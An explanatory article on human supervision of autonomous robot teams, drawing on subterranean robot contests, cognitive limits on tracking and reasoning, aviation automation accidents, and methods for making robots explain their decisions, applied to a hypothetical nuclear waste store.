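Another problem with the waypoint analysis is that its printed test values don't follow from the sums of squares beside them. Recalculating from those sums gives 4.1 instead of 0.12 for the test of whether the effect of expertise differed between tunnels. A value of 4.1 would be significant, but Jiang and colleagues report no such difference. The mistake could be in either set of numbers.

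The value of patience also depends on how much harm a delay can do. In the simulated tunnels, a late intervention only lost exploration time. The experienced users' habit of waiting would suit a rover stuck in an empty aisle, but the novices' caution might be better for one next to a drum.

### One supervisor for a team underground

The maps for those tunnels came from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots searched underground courses for objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins. At the final in Kentucky in September 2021, only one human supervisor per team could interact with the robots. The main run lasted an hour. There were 40 objects, and a team scored a point for each one it identified and located to within 5 metres.

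*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the winning team changed the supervisor's job as its robots improved. At the first event, the supervisor told each robot where to go and how to get there. By the final, the supervisor coordinated the group and let the robots navigate on their own.

Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, give an unusually detailed record of the interventions by Team MARBLE, which came third with 18 objects. It sent in only four robots so that the supervisor could keep track of them. Apart from launching them, the supervisor took manual control five times:

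| Purpose | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a narrow cave passage | 4 minutes | Reached a new cavern and scored points |
| Cross a foggy tunnel | 9 minutes 58 seconds | Reached new areas and scored points |
| Turn a robot away from the exit | 24 seconds | Worked, but was probably unnecessary |
| Take a robot down stairs | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Failed because the radio link kept dropping |
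| Turn another robot away from the exit | 21 seconds | Worked, but was probably unnecessary |

Biggie and Heckman report in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* that the narrow passage and the fog together led to eight of the team's 18 points. (The text credits two to the passage and six to the fog, while the table of interventions reverses the numbers.) The robots hadn't gone in by themselves because their planning software avoided the passage, where a robot was more likely to get stuck, and had no information that the obstruction in the tunnel was only fog. The interventions helped because the supervisor could see both and judge that the unexplored space beyond was worth the risk.

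They also took up 14 of the 60 minutes, and the supervisor had other work. The robots passed six objects that their software failed to report. Information about three of these reached the supervisor, who missed them because of the workload. Twenty-two seconds after the attempt on the stairs began, another robot slipped on a slick rock elsewhere and was out of the contest. Nobody was free to try to prevent the accident, though a watching supervisor might not have prevented it either, since people who walked the course afterwards also fell.

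One contest run can't show what the same robots would have done without a supervisor. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) compares runs with and without an operator directing the robots, using those of the CSIRO team, which had tied for the top score in the final. Two expert operators each supervised three or four robots in half-hour missions on three outdoor courses. After each mission, the operators watched the robots search the same course but were not allowed to direct them. In both conditions, the operators checked the robots' reports before submitting them.

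The supervised teams found 90 of 96 objects, and the unsupervised robots found 81. (The unsupervised robots' separate mission results add up to only 79, apparently because the total includes two late reports.) Most of the advantage came from a single pair of missions, in which the supervised team found 14 objects and the robots alone found 7. An added obstacle had created a narrow gap on that course. One robot got through but then generated no further task for itself, and the operator thought a couple of waypoints would have got it going again. In the other pairs, supervision made little or no difference.

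With supervision, operators also took longer to look at a report after a robot detected an object, an average of 1 minute 43 seconds compared with 1 minute 8 seconds without. The order of the missions may explain part of the difference, since the operators already knew the course when they watched the robots alone. There were two emergency stops with supervision and three without, too few to show that supervision made the robots safer. Safety staff also walked beside the robots, and one operator said he left worrying about safety to them, which a supervisor of rovers in a waste store can't do.

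Taking manual control sometimes did harm. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who didn't trust the robots took over and rolled them over, damaging the hardware. Manual control also takes all of a person's attention. As an operator told Robinson and colleagues, "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". For 70 per cent of the mission time, the robots drove themselves while the operator influenced which areas they explored first.

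For the store, this suggests trying a waypoint before the joystick, and using the joystick only when the link is steady and the other rovers can safely wait. It also suggests an alert for each type of fault the rover can detect. The CSIRO operators weren't told directly of a motor fault, and discovered one only when they got round to that robot and saw that it hadn't moved.

After watching the unsupervised missions, the operators trusted the robots more and expected to intervene less. This was reasonable because the robots had just performed well, but complacency also begins this way. Even after taking part in about 100 runs each, the operators couldn't always tell what the robots were trying to do, so their trust didn't come from understanding the robots.

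## Finding where the supervisor's understanding gives out

A supervisor has to work out what a robot is doing, why, what it will do next, and whether it is faulty. Earl Wiener, who studied newly automated airliner cockpits for NASA in the 1980s, reported that pilots kept asking the first three of these questions about the automation, even though they were aboard the aircraft.

If the radio works, a map can show what a rover is doing. The reason is harder to find because it lies in the rover's planning software, but a supervisor needs it to judge whether the rover is working properly and what it will do next. A rover that has stopped to let another one pass will soon move again, but on the map it looks the same as one stranded by a burnt-out motor.

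### Three reasons for not knowing

A supervisor may be able to understand any one rover when she looks at it but have too many to watch. The answer she needs may depend on more conditions than she can think about together, or the data she receives may fit several answers.

| What goes wrong | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too much to follow | She is right about any rover she has time to look at | Fewer rovers or more staff |
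| Too much to combine | She has all the facts and enough time, and still gets the answer wrong | An explanation that picks out the conditions that mattered |
| Too little to go on | An expert with the same data and unlimited time can't answer either | More information from inside the robot |

This division is a practical tool, not an established theory, and the causes overlap. A supervisor rushing between rovers also has less capacity left for a difficult one. It is still worth separating the causes, because the wrong remedy can be expensive and achieve nothing. If the screen doesn't show the data a supervisor needs, for example, adding a second supervisor at the same screen won't supply it.

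### How many things a person can follow

In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) tested how many moving objects people can track at once. Seven students looked at ten identical plus signs on a screen. One to five signs flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets, then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. The students had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen and press a key if a square briefly replaced a target, but not if it replaced another sign.

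With five targets, the students still responded correctly 85.6 per cent of the time. Individual students missed between 6 and 28 per cent of the squares with five targets, compared with 0 to 8 per cent with one. In a second experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that a person who checked the targets one after another would be right at most about 40 per cent of the time. The participants were right 87 per cent of the time, so they seem to have followed several targets at once.

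The limit of five doesn't apply to rovers, however. The students had to remember which of the identical signs were targets, but a map can label every rover with its number. Rovers also move slowly across a map, and some vision researchers have since argued that the speed and spacing of the objects matter more than any fixed number. On the other hand, the students only had to know which signs were targets, and didn't have to say what a sign was doing or why.

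Experience helps with tracking. Allen, McGeorge and colleagues (2004), in *Attention and expertise in multiple target tracking*, found that professional radar operators did better than students in every condition. The experiment didn't follow anyone through training, so part of that advantage may come from how employers select radar operators. A second task, sorting digits into categories, showed that tracking still used up attention in both groups. An experienced supervisor who talks on the radio while watching the map should therefore expect to track less.

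The supervisor has to remember whatever she isn't looking at. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan brought together evidence that people can hold about four chunks in mind at once, fewer than the seven in a famous but rougher earlier estimate. A chunk is a group of items that memory treats as one, such as the letters of a familiar word. In *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), Cowan puts the limit at three to five meaningful items in young adults. The limit is clearest when people can't group the items or rehearse them silently.

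Grouping can help people remember more items. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented silent rehearsal. People recalled about three chunks whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned well, so they remembered roughly twice as many words with pairs. A supervisor who knows that rovers 1, 2 and 3 always work the east side together can remember them as one item. This stops working when rover 2 leaves the group, which is also when she needs to know about it separately.

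Two of the pilots who tried the mixed-reality display built by Xu and colleagues also suggested grouping the drones, for example by the building they were inspecting. Scores for knowing which buildings had drones at work rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with fifteen. But there were only five buildings, so with fifteen drones a pilot could probably score well by guessing that every building had one.

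People can also remember the right facts and attach them to the wrong things. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word at random. Longer lists caused more errors, but people mostly confused the word with another from the same list and hardly ever with a word they hadn't seen. In the store, the supervisor might remember that one rover is low on charge and another is waiting for consent, but confuse which is which. A consent button that shows the rover's number, position and camera picture protects against this better than telling the supervisor to concentrate.

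### How many conditions a person can combine

Unlimited time to watch one rover doesn't help a supervisor if its behaviour depends on too many conditions at once. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) measured this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. A later version of the task, in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, used people's taste in cakes. People might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but by an amount that depends on the flavour, and the effect of flavour might depend on whether the cake has icing.

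According to an announcement by the University of Queensland (2005), 30 academics each saw a set of bar graphs and an incomplete description of the interaction, which they had to complete to match the graphs. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and with five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. One comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most a person can relate at once.

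Halford also warned that people under pressure may carry on with a simpler version of the task that leaves out some variables. A supervisor who doesn't notice she has dropped a condition will act on the wrong answer, which is more worrying than if she knew she was lost and could stop the rovers.

Most work is easier to divide into parts than the graph problems, which were deliberately made hard to divide. *Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways people simplify a problem. They can split it into smaller problems and solve those in turn, or they can merge several variables into one. A speedometer merges distance and time into the position of a pointer. The driver no longer has to relate the two, but can't tell from the pointer how the speed would change if the distance did.

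A rover display can merge variables in the same way, for example by combining charge, distance to the charger and the usual rate of drain into "40 minutes in reserve". The supervisor can compare six such numbers at a glance. But if one suddenly falls to 15, she can't tell whether the battery is failing or the rover has taken a long detour, so the display also needs a way to show her the separate variables.

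With training and good displays, supervisors can therefore handle systems with far more than four variables. The laboratory limits still apply to whatever they haven't learned to group, split or merge. That usually includes rare combinations, which they don't see often enough to learn.

### Why rover 3 stopped

Suppose each of the six rovers is always in one of five modes: patrolling, measuring, waiting, returning to charge or under manual control. The team then has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible joint states. A seventh rover would raise this to 78,125.

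A supervisor doesn't have to think about all 15,625 joint states of the six rovers. If the rovers never affected each other, she would only need to learn what each mode means for one rover. If they interfere only in pairs, as when two want the same aisle, there are 15 pairs with 25 combinations of modes each, or 375 cases, and most of those are harmless. The joint states start to matter when a rover's behaviour depends on several things at once, including some that involve other rovers.

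Rover 3 has just stopped at a junction on the way to its next reading. Three routes lead there:

- The shortest goes through an aisle that the software has closed, because rover 1 measured radiation there above a fixed limit.
- The next goes through aisle 5, which rover 5 has reserved so that the two don't meet.
- The longest runs behind the north wall, where there is no radio. A rover may go there only with at least 40 per cent charge, so that it can get out without help. Rover 3 has 35 per cent.

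The rover stopped because of a combination of four yes-or-no conditions involving radiation, another rover's reserved path, radio and battery. The conditions have 16 possible combinations, and the rover stops in only one of them, so it would have driven on if any condition had been different.

Rover 3 looks normal on the screen. The radio works where it is standing, the radiation there is low, and its 35 per cent charge would be ample for either of the other routes. The high reading came from rover 1, and the reservation is listed under rover 5. A supervisor who looks only at rover 3 might reasonably decide it is faulty. One who notices the reservation but not the rest might cancel it and send rover 3 into a narrow aisle with rover 5 coming the other way.

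She can make the problem easier by checking one route at a time, since she then has to combine at most two conditions, for the route behind the wall. But this works only while the routes are independent. Suppose the charge rover 3 needs also depends on how long it may have to wait behind the wall for rover 5 to leave aisle 5. Suppose too that rover 5 keeps its reservation longer when its radio is weak. To judge whether rover 3 has enough charge, she now has to consider rover 5's reservation and radio as well. Fewer rovers would make such cases rarer but no easier to understand when they occur. One message listing the conditions that stopped the rover would help much more.

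### Automation surprises

Pilots have had this trouble for decades. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots work with automated cockpits, described "automation surprises", in which the automation does something the crew did not expect. A frequent cause is mode confusion, where a person believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another, so a familiar command has an unfamiliar result.

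In July 2013 Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot wanted to descend but had selected a mode in which the autopilot began to climb. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Together, these actions put the autothrottle, which normally maintains the aircraft's speed, into a holding mode in which it no longer controlled speed. The pilot assumed that it still did. The speed fell to about 103 knots, when the crew had meant to fly at 137.

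The cockpit display showed the holding mode, and the airspeed was in view throughout, so the crew had enough data. The Board blamed poor monitoring of the speed, among other things. It also listed as contributing causes the complexity of the automation and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and the airline's training. Both criticisms can be right, because the pilot's actions had turned off the speed control as a side effect, and someone who doesn't know that this can happen has little reason to look for it.

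A rover that ignores new waypoints while returning to charge could produce a similar surprise. The supervisor sends it to aisle 2, sees it move off and assumes it is following the command. She will find out otherwise only if she checks again, and until then she may send another rover elsewhere because she thinks aisle 2 is covered. A mode label helps, but she also needs to know what caused the last mode change and which commands the rover will ignore until the next one.

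### What behaviour can't settle

Sometimes the supervisor can follow the rover and combine everything she knows, but still lack the data to find the answer. Suppose dust on rover 3's laser scanner makes it register an obstacle that isn't there. The rover stops, as it would for a real obstacle just outside the camera's view. If the control room receives only the rover's position, radiation reading and camera picture, she can't tell the two causes apart, even after watching for another hour. A raw laser scan or a sensor self-test might immediately show which is right.

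Predicting what a robot will do in new conditions is harder still. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out mathematically how much an observer can learn about this from past behaviour alone. Their agent is any AI system that makes decisions, and they assume the following:

- The agent behaves as if it had a world model, an internal picture of what causes what.
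- It chooses the decision that its world model predicts will have the best average result, by a measure that the observer can also see.
- Its world model is right about the effects of every decision in the conditions where the observer has watched it. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- The observer knows how often each decision led to each result in those conditions, and knows exactly what is about to change.

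These assumptions favor the observer, because a real supervisor has seen only some of the decisions and doesn't know the exact objective of the rover's planner.

Take the simplest case, in which the agent chooses between decisions A and B, each of which succeeds or fails, and a condition z that used to hold only sometimes will now always hold. The observer can be sure that the agent won't choose B only if

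P_A(z and success) + P_B(z and failure) > 1

P_A(z and success) is the share of all observed uses of A in which z held and A succeeded. P_B(z and failure) is the share of all observed uses of B in which z held and B failed.

The formula is so strict because nobody saw what would have happened if z had held in the cases where it didn't. The agent's world model may contain any belief about those outcomes that fits the observations, including that A would always have failed and B would always have succeeded. The observer can rule out B only if A still does better than B under that belief.

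Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. It will now advise patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a value seen in 40 per cent of earlier cases. The sum for ruling out one treatment is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the sum for the other is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, so neither exceeds 1. Everything the AI has done so far fits two world models under which opposite treatments are better for the new patients.

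If the agent's decision doesn't affect whether z holds, neither share can be larger than the frequency of z. The sum can then exceed 1 only if z held in more than half of the observed cases, which would mean z was hardly new. Suppose a rover with a learned planner can either wait at a blocked aisle or take a detour. The store's floor has been wet on 20 per cent of rounds, and a leaking pipe now keeps it wet all the time. Each share is at most 0.2, so the sum can't exceed 0.4, and no record of the rover's past behaviour, however long, can rule out either choice.

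The rover's behaviour on wet days may not show what it will do when the floor is wet on a busy day. The floor may have been wet mainly on cleaning days, when few other rovers were out and a detour was easy. The observer doesn't know whether the planner learned to respond to the wet floor or to the light traffic. Knowing that no such hidden cause exists would narrow the possibilities, as would watching the rover in several different settings, which is a reason to vary the trials before it goes into the store. If the rover detects only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out anything from its past behaviour.

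Relaxing the assumptions generally makes prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues let the medical AI's world model be slightly wrong about the treatments' effects, the first sum fell from 0.6 to 0.45 and the second from 0.2 to 0.12.

The theorem is about certainty, so a supervisor who expects the rover to do what it usually does may still be right nearly every time. The theorem also matters less for a rover that follows fixed rules, because engineers can read the rules. If the rover has a learned planner, a site that has to exclude an action, such as touching a drum, needs enforced limits, because the rover could do something it has never done before. To know what the rover will probably do within those limits, the supervisor needs information from inside the planner, such as the options it is comparing and the predicted result of each.

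### Testing the supervisor's understanding

A supervisor can finish a quiet shift without mistakes even if she understands little of what is happening, so a site has to test her understanding directly. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in the 1980s. An experimenter pauses a simulation, hides the screens and asks the supervisor what is going on, then compares her answers with the simulator's records.

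Xu and colleagues paused each run of their drone study three times to ask the pilots what had caused each drone to stop, and how many drones were likely to stop within the next minute. The average score for causes fell from 0.88 with five drones to 0.56 with ten, while the score for predictions fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. With six pilots, this difference could be due to chance, but it is still a reason for sites to ask both questions, since asking only for predictions might have missed most of the decline.

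Pauses have drawbacks. Senaratne and colleagues note that many real missions can't stop at random moments, and that the questions can change what people pay attention to afterwards. The store should therefore use a simulator, vary the questions and choose the moments of the pauses without telling the supervisor. For the stop at the junction, the questions might be these:

| What she has to infer | Question | Correct answer |
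|---|---|---|
| What it is doing | Which rovers have stopped? | Rover 3 |
| Why | Name every single change that would let it move | A lower radiation reading in the closed aisle, the release of aisle 5, radio behind the wall, or 5 points more charge |
| What it will do next | What happens when rover 5 leaves aisle 5? | Rover 3 drives through it |
| Whether it is faulty | Does it need repair? | No |

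The supervisor's predictions should be compared with those of someone who always predicts "no change". If a rover carries on as before in 95 minutes out of 100, that person will be right 95 per cent of the time without understanding the rover. Some of the pauses should therefore come just before a rover changes what it is doing. The supervisor should also predict how the rovers will respond to conditions she hasn't seen in training, because she may have learned their habits without learning the reasons for them.

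For the last test, an engineer plants a fault, such as a dirty scanner or a slipping wheel, and the supervisor has to name the cause. About half of the stops should be healthy ones, or she could pass by calling everything a fault. Someone who guesses among five possible causes has about a 3 per cent chance of getting at least five out of ten faults right. Five correct answers therefore suggest some understanding, but she would still have treated the other five faults wrongly.

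When a supervisor gets an answer wrong, the trainer can find out why by repeating the situation. The trainer first shows it to her again with only the affected rover needing attention, all the data available and plenty of time. If she gets it right, she had too much to follow. If she is still wrong, an engineer who knows the rovers tries with the same data. If the engineer succeeds, the supervisor either had too much to combine or didn't know the rules. The trainer can tell which by teaching her the rules and testing her on a new case. If the engineer fails too, the screen doesn't show enough information to determine the answer, and more training won't change that.

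## Building a robot that can explain itself

When the screen doesn't show why a rover has stopped, the rover has to send the reason. Its engineers must decide in advance which questions it should answer and make it record the data needed to answer them. They also need a way to check that the reason it gives is the real one.

### Who asks, and how much time they have

In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2022), Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell advise designers to first consider who will depend on the explanations and in what situations. In the nuclear industry, these people include the regulator as well as the supervisor. In an emergency, a less detailed answer may be better because a long one takes time the supervisor needs to avert the danger.

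For the waste store, a first list might look like this:

| Who asks | Question | Time available | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor during a shift | Why has rover 3 stopped? | Seconds | It is waiting for rover 5 to leave aisle 5, and has found no fault |
| Supervisor after a shift | Why did it go to C instead of B? | Minutes | The obstacle it detected, with a picture |
| Nuclear inspector | Why can't it go to X? | Hours | The rule, the measured distance, and the chance to ask about other places |
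| Engineer | Why did the planner reject a route? | Days | The full record of sensor data, plans and choices |

Agrawal and colleagues give designers of rescue drones four questions to discuss with users: in which situations people will want the drone to explain itself, why they will want it then, what information the explanation needs, and when a person might overrule the drone after hearing it. The last question is the most useful for setting priorities, because an explanation that can't change what the supervisor does in the next minute can wait until the end of the shift.

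Agrawal and colleagues also want the explanation to include what the drone knew when it made the decision. If a rover used its current readings to explain why it stopped ten minutes ago, it might describe the aisle as it is now, after staff have cleared it.

### Routing everything through one component

In a paper dated October 2022 and posted online in 2026, Luckcuck and colleagues describe a design in which all the robot's information passes through a "central executive". This consists of an agent that makes the high-level decisions and an explainer that keeps the record and answers questions.

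The agent is of a type called belief-desire-intention (BDI). Its beliefs are statements about itself and its surroundings that it treats as true, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. A decision goes through these steps:

1. A sensor detects something, and software turns the raw data into a form the agent can use.
2. The agent adds a belief, such as "there is an obstacle between A and B".
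3. It compares its beliefs with a set of plans that engineers wrote for the mission, and chooses one.
4. It sends instructions to the motors and follows the plan until new information triggers a different one.
5. The explainer stores the raw data, the belief, the chosen plan and what triggered it.

Machine learning handles only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera pictures. Other components may exchange messages directly, which prevents bottlenecks, but the central executive must receive the same messages at the same time. If a component works entirely separately, the explainer has no record of what it did and cannot explain it.

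In a team of rovers, the record also has to include the messages they send each other. Without those messages, rover 3 could explain only part of its stop at the junction. If each rover stores its own record, the supervisor can't question a rover behind the north wall until it is back in radio contact.

### Why C instead of B, and why not X?

Luckcuck and colleagues illustrate the design with a rover in a nuclear waste store. The rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when its agent interprets sensor data as an obstacle. Because the rover must not collide with obstacles, it abandons B and goes to C.

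The operator then asks, "why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?" The explainer looks up the change of plan, finds the belief that triggered it, and answers that the sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover isn't supposed to hit obstacles. It can add a picture of the obstacle, which is useful because the belief may be wrong. If dust on the laser scanner produced the belief, the explanation still gives the real reason for the detour, and the picture lets the operator see that nothing was in the way.

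In the other example, a nuclear inspector wants to check that the rover won't choose to break a safety rule. The inspector asks why it can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The record doesn't contain the answer because the rover has never tried to go there. The explainer therefore requests a dry run, in which the agent evaluates the instruction "go to X" without moving the rover. The agent finds the relevant plan, can't carry it out, and reports the condition that failed. The explainer answers that, according to the map, X is closer to a drum than the rover may go.

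An ordinary BDI agent evaluates an instruction only in order to act on it, so engineers would have to modify it to do a dry run. An inspector could then ask the software dozens of such questions before anyone connects it to a real rover. But each answer depends on the agent's beliefs at that moment. If staff have moved a drum next to X and the map is out of date, the dry run will show that the rover would still go there.

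The design doesn't specify how the explainer should choose among many true reasons. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a method. The agent's options form a tree, in which each goal branches into the ways of achieving it. The possible reasons for an action are the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that did or didn't hold, and the agent's preferences among the available options.

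Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It can use its own staff card or a colleague's to get coffee from the kitchen, go to Ann's office if she is in, or pay at a shop. It fetches its own card. Asked why, it has six reasons to give:

- It wants coffee from the kitchen.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann isn't in her office.
- It prefers the kitchen to the shop.
- It has its own card.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.

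If someone asks why the robot fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only the last two reasons remain. The other four explain why it chose the kitchen and would be the same with either card. The method finds where the two options branch in the tree and drops the reasons that apply to both. If the question names no alternative, the method collects the reasons against every alternative that was possible.

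If a supervisor asks rover 3, "Why did you stop instead of taking aisle 5?", it answers that rover 5 has reserved the aisle. When asked only "Why did you stop?", it lists all four conditions, including the low charge and the lack of radio behind the wall. A supervisor who hears only the short answer could easily assume that aisle 5 is the only way out, so the display should also offer the longer one. Winikoff also tested contrastive answers on people, with mixed results.

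### Checking the agent's decisions before it runs

An inspector who asks about fifty waypoints tests fifty cases, but with a BDI agent, engineers can check every case the program allows. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest writing the agent in the language GWENDOLEN, for which a checking program, Agent Java PathFinder, already exists. The checker searches the possible runs of the code the rover will use for one that breaks a stated rule. Engineers do this beforehand, so it doesn't slow the rover down.

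They write the rule in a logic that covers time as well as the agent's beliefs and intentions. For the store, a rule might be

always (believes "X is too close to a drum" → does not intend "go to X")

Suppose the agent's decision depends on four yes-or-no beliefs. These have 16 combinations, so five decisions in a row allow 16⁵ sequences, more than a million. Testers could try only a small share of them, but a checker can cover them all because many sequences lead to the same state, which it needs to examine only once. If it finds a violation, it can show the engineers the sequence that caused it.

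The proof covers what the agent decides given its beliefs, and the beliefs can be false. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of proving that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A rover with slipping wheels could believe this while in the wrong aisle. The proof also doesn't cover the image-recognition software that supplies some of the beliefs, so the site still needs the rover's separate obstacle stop and enforced limits.

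Luckcuck and colleagues propose this design but have not built it. They offer no evidence that it works on a real rover, that the dry run is practical, or that anyone finds the answers helpful. The design is attractive mainly because the explainer uses the same beliefs and plans that produced the decision.

### When the supervisor has a fact wrong

A correct answer can still fail to give the supervisor what they need. According to *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), a person who can see what is happening may still ask for an explanation because their knowledge of the task is incomplete or wrong, or because they can't carry out the reasoning. Research on automated planning, in which software works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, has a separate remedy for each problem.

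Model reconciliation corrects the person's knowledge of the task. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues objected that planning software usually explained itself in terms of its own model, as though the listener shared it. They compared two models of the task, the robot's and the person's. Each contains the starting situation, the goal, and what every action requires, changes and costs.

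Let C(π, R) be the cost of plan π according to R, and C*(R) the cost of the cheapest plan in R. The robot's plan needs explaining if

C(π, R) = C*(R), but C(π, H) > C*(H)

In words, the plan is the best one in the robot's model, but the person's model contains a better one. An explanation is a set of corrections to H, all of which must agree with R. It is complete if it produces a corrected model H′ in which the plan is the best available:

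C(π, H′) = C*(H′)

The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation in the same way.

Suppose rover 2 can reach a rack through aisle 2, which is 40 metres long, or aisle 4, which is 60. At the rover's usual 0.5 metres per second, the trips take 80 and 120 seconds. The rover chooses aisle 4, and the supervisor wonders why it is wasting 40 seconds. She doesn't know that the floor of aisle 2 is wet, which limits the rover to 0.2 metres per second there.

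| | Aisle 2 | Aisle 4 | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover's model | 200 seconds | 120 seconds | Aisle 4 |
| Supervisor's model | 80 seconds | 120 seconds | Aisle 2 |
| Her model after one correction | 200 seconds | 120 seconds | Aisle 4 |

The rover can fully explain itself with one correction, "the speed limit in aisle 2 is 0.2 metres per second." The supervisor may also be wrong about where the spare charger is, but the rover doesn't need to mention that here.

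Chakraborti and colleagues' program finds the smallest complete explanation by starting with the person's model and trying corrections, first one at a time and then in combination, until the robot's plan is the best one under the corrected model. They tested it on standard planning problems, including some about rovers, after randomly deleting parts of the model to imitate a person's incomplete knowledge. In the four rover problems, the person's model differed from the robot's in ten places, but one or two corrections were enough. Finding them took between 13 and 105 seconds on 2017 computers. In a problem about stacking blocks, increasing the number of differences from three to ten raised the search time from 18 seconds to nearly two hours, which an engineer might accept but which is too long for a supervisor whose rover has stopped.

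The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. The Fetch robot has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. If a person expects the robot to drive off at once, "driving requires a tucked arm" explains the extra step. If the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because they don't know that tucking the arm lowers it. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stricter kind of explanation that still works after any further corrections to the person's understanding, but finding one took between 34 and 63 minutes in the rover problems.

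A larger difficulty is that the robot needs an accurate model of what the person believes. The 2017 paper assumes it has one. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, since nobody wants to describe their entire mental model to a machine. Its method uses a language model to predict, from the person's question and the robot's own data, where the person's mental model differs from the robot's. This is much more practical, but the prediction can be wrong, and the rover may then correct a belief the supervisor never held.

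When a robot and its supervisor disagree, the supervisor may be right. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue that can update either the person's model or the robot's, and that begins when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect. If the supervisor knows that staff moved a drum yesterday and the rover's map still shows it in the old place, the map needs correcting. A rover that could only explain its map could mislead the supervisor about where the drum is.

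### When the supervisor has the facts but can't work it out

Inference reconciliation helps a person who already has the right model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, define it in terms of a planner A and the person's own reasoning A_H. Both start from the same problem Π and look for a plan with the same property τ, such as being the shortest. The planner finds the plan π and the person doesn't:

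A: Π × τ ↦ π, but A_H: Π × τ ↛ π

An explanation is whatever lets the person reason from the problem to the plan, while the problem stays the same. Model reconciliation instead corrects the person's version of the problem and assumes that they can reason as well as the planner.

Suppose rover 4 starts at the door, has to take readings at points A, B and C in any order, and must finish at the charger. The supervisor can see all the distances, in metres:

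| | A | B | C | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 10 | 20 | 30 | not needed |
| A | | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| B | | | 15 | 30 |
| C | | | | 25 |

The rover goes to B first, although A is much closer, and the supervisor asks why. No missing fact would help her. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such a question as an extra constraint on the plan, which here is "start with A". The planner then solves the problem again with the constraint and compares the results:

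- Best round that starts with A: 10 + 25 + 15 + 25 = 75 metres
- Chosen round, B, C, A: 20 + 15 + 20 + 10 = 65 metres

The rover can answer that starting with A would add at least 10 metres. It can also give her a simplified version of the problem, in which A is a good last stop because it is next to the charger. The distance comparison proves that starting with A makes the route longer, but the simplified version is probably more useful to her because she can apply it to the next round. With three points, she could have checked all six orders by hand, but eight points have 40,320 orders, which is too many to check that way.

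The 2020 survey also covers problems with no solution. One method looks for a change to the starting facts that would make the problem solvable. For rover 3 at its junction, five more points of charge would be enough. From this, the supervisor learns why the rover stopped and what she could do about it.

A rover usually can't tell whether a puzzled supervisor lacks a fact or can't combine the facts she has. In the wet-floor case, "aisle 2 would take 200 seconds" doesn't help a supervisor who is sure it takes 80, and she may decide that the planner is broken. The rover can cover both possibilities by giving the comparison and the main fact behind it, as in "aisle 2 would take 80 seconds longer because the floor is wet." *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites evidence that people accept model reconciliation for simple planning problems, but a supervisor can accept an explanation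 without understanding it.

### Controllers with no readable reasons

The methods so far need beliefs, rules or costs that a program can look up. A neural network that turns camera pictures directly into wheel speeds has only millions of numbers, none of which means "obstacle" on its own.

One approach is to fit a simpler stand-in model to the network's behaviour. Engineers record many situations together with what the controller did in each, then look for a small set of rules that reproduces its choices. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, list linear model trees as one kind that can work in real time. Such a tree sorts situations into groups and uses a simple formula in each. For a rover's speed, it might find these rules:

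- If the nearest obstacle is more than 2 metres away, drive at 0.5 metres per second.
- Otherwise, drive at 0.25 times the distance in metres.

Other stand-ins approximate a single decision or a whole controller. LIME, a machine-learning method, varies the input around one decision and fits a simple model to that decision alone. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues also describes stand-ins for a whole controller, such as a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Policy summaries shorten a long pattern of behaviour by leaving out less important details or grouping actions under subgoals.

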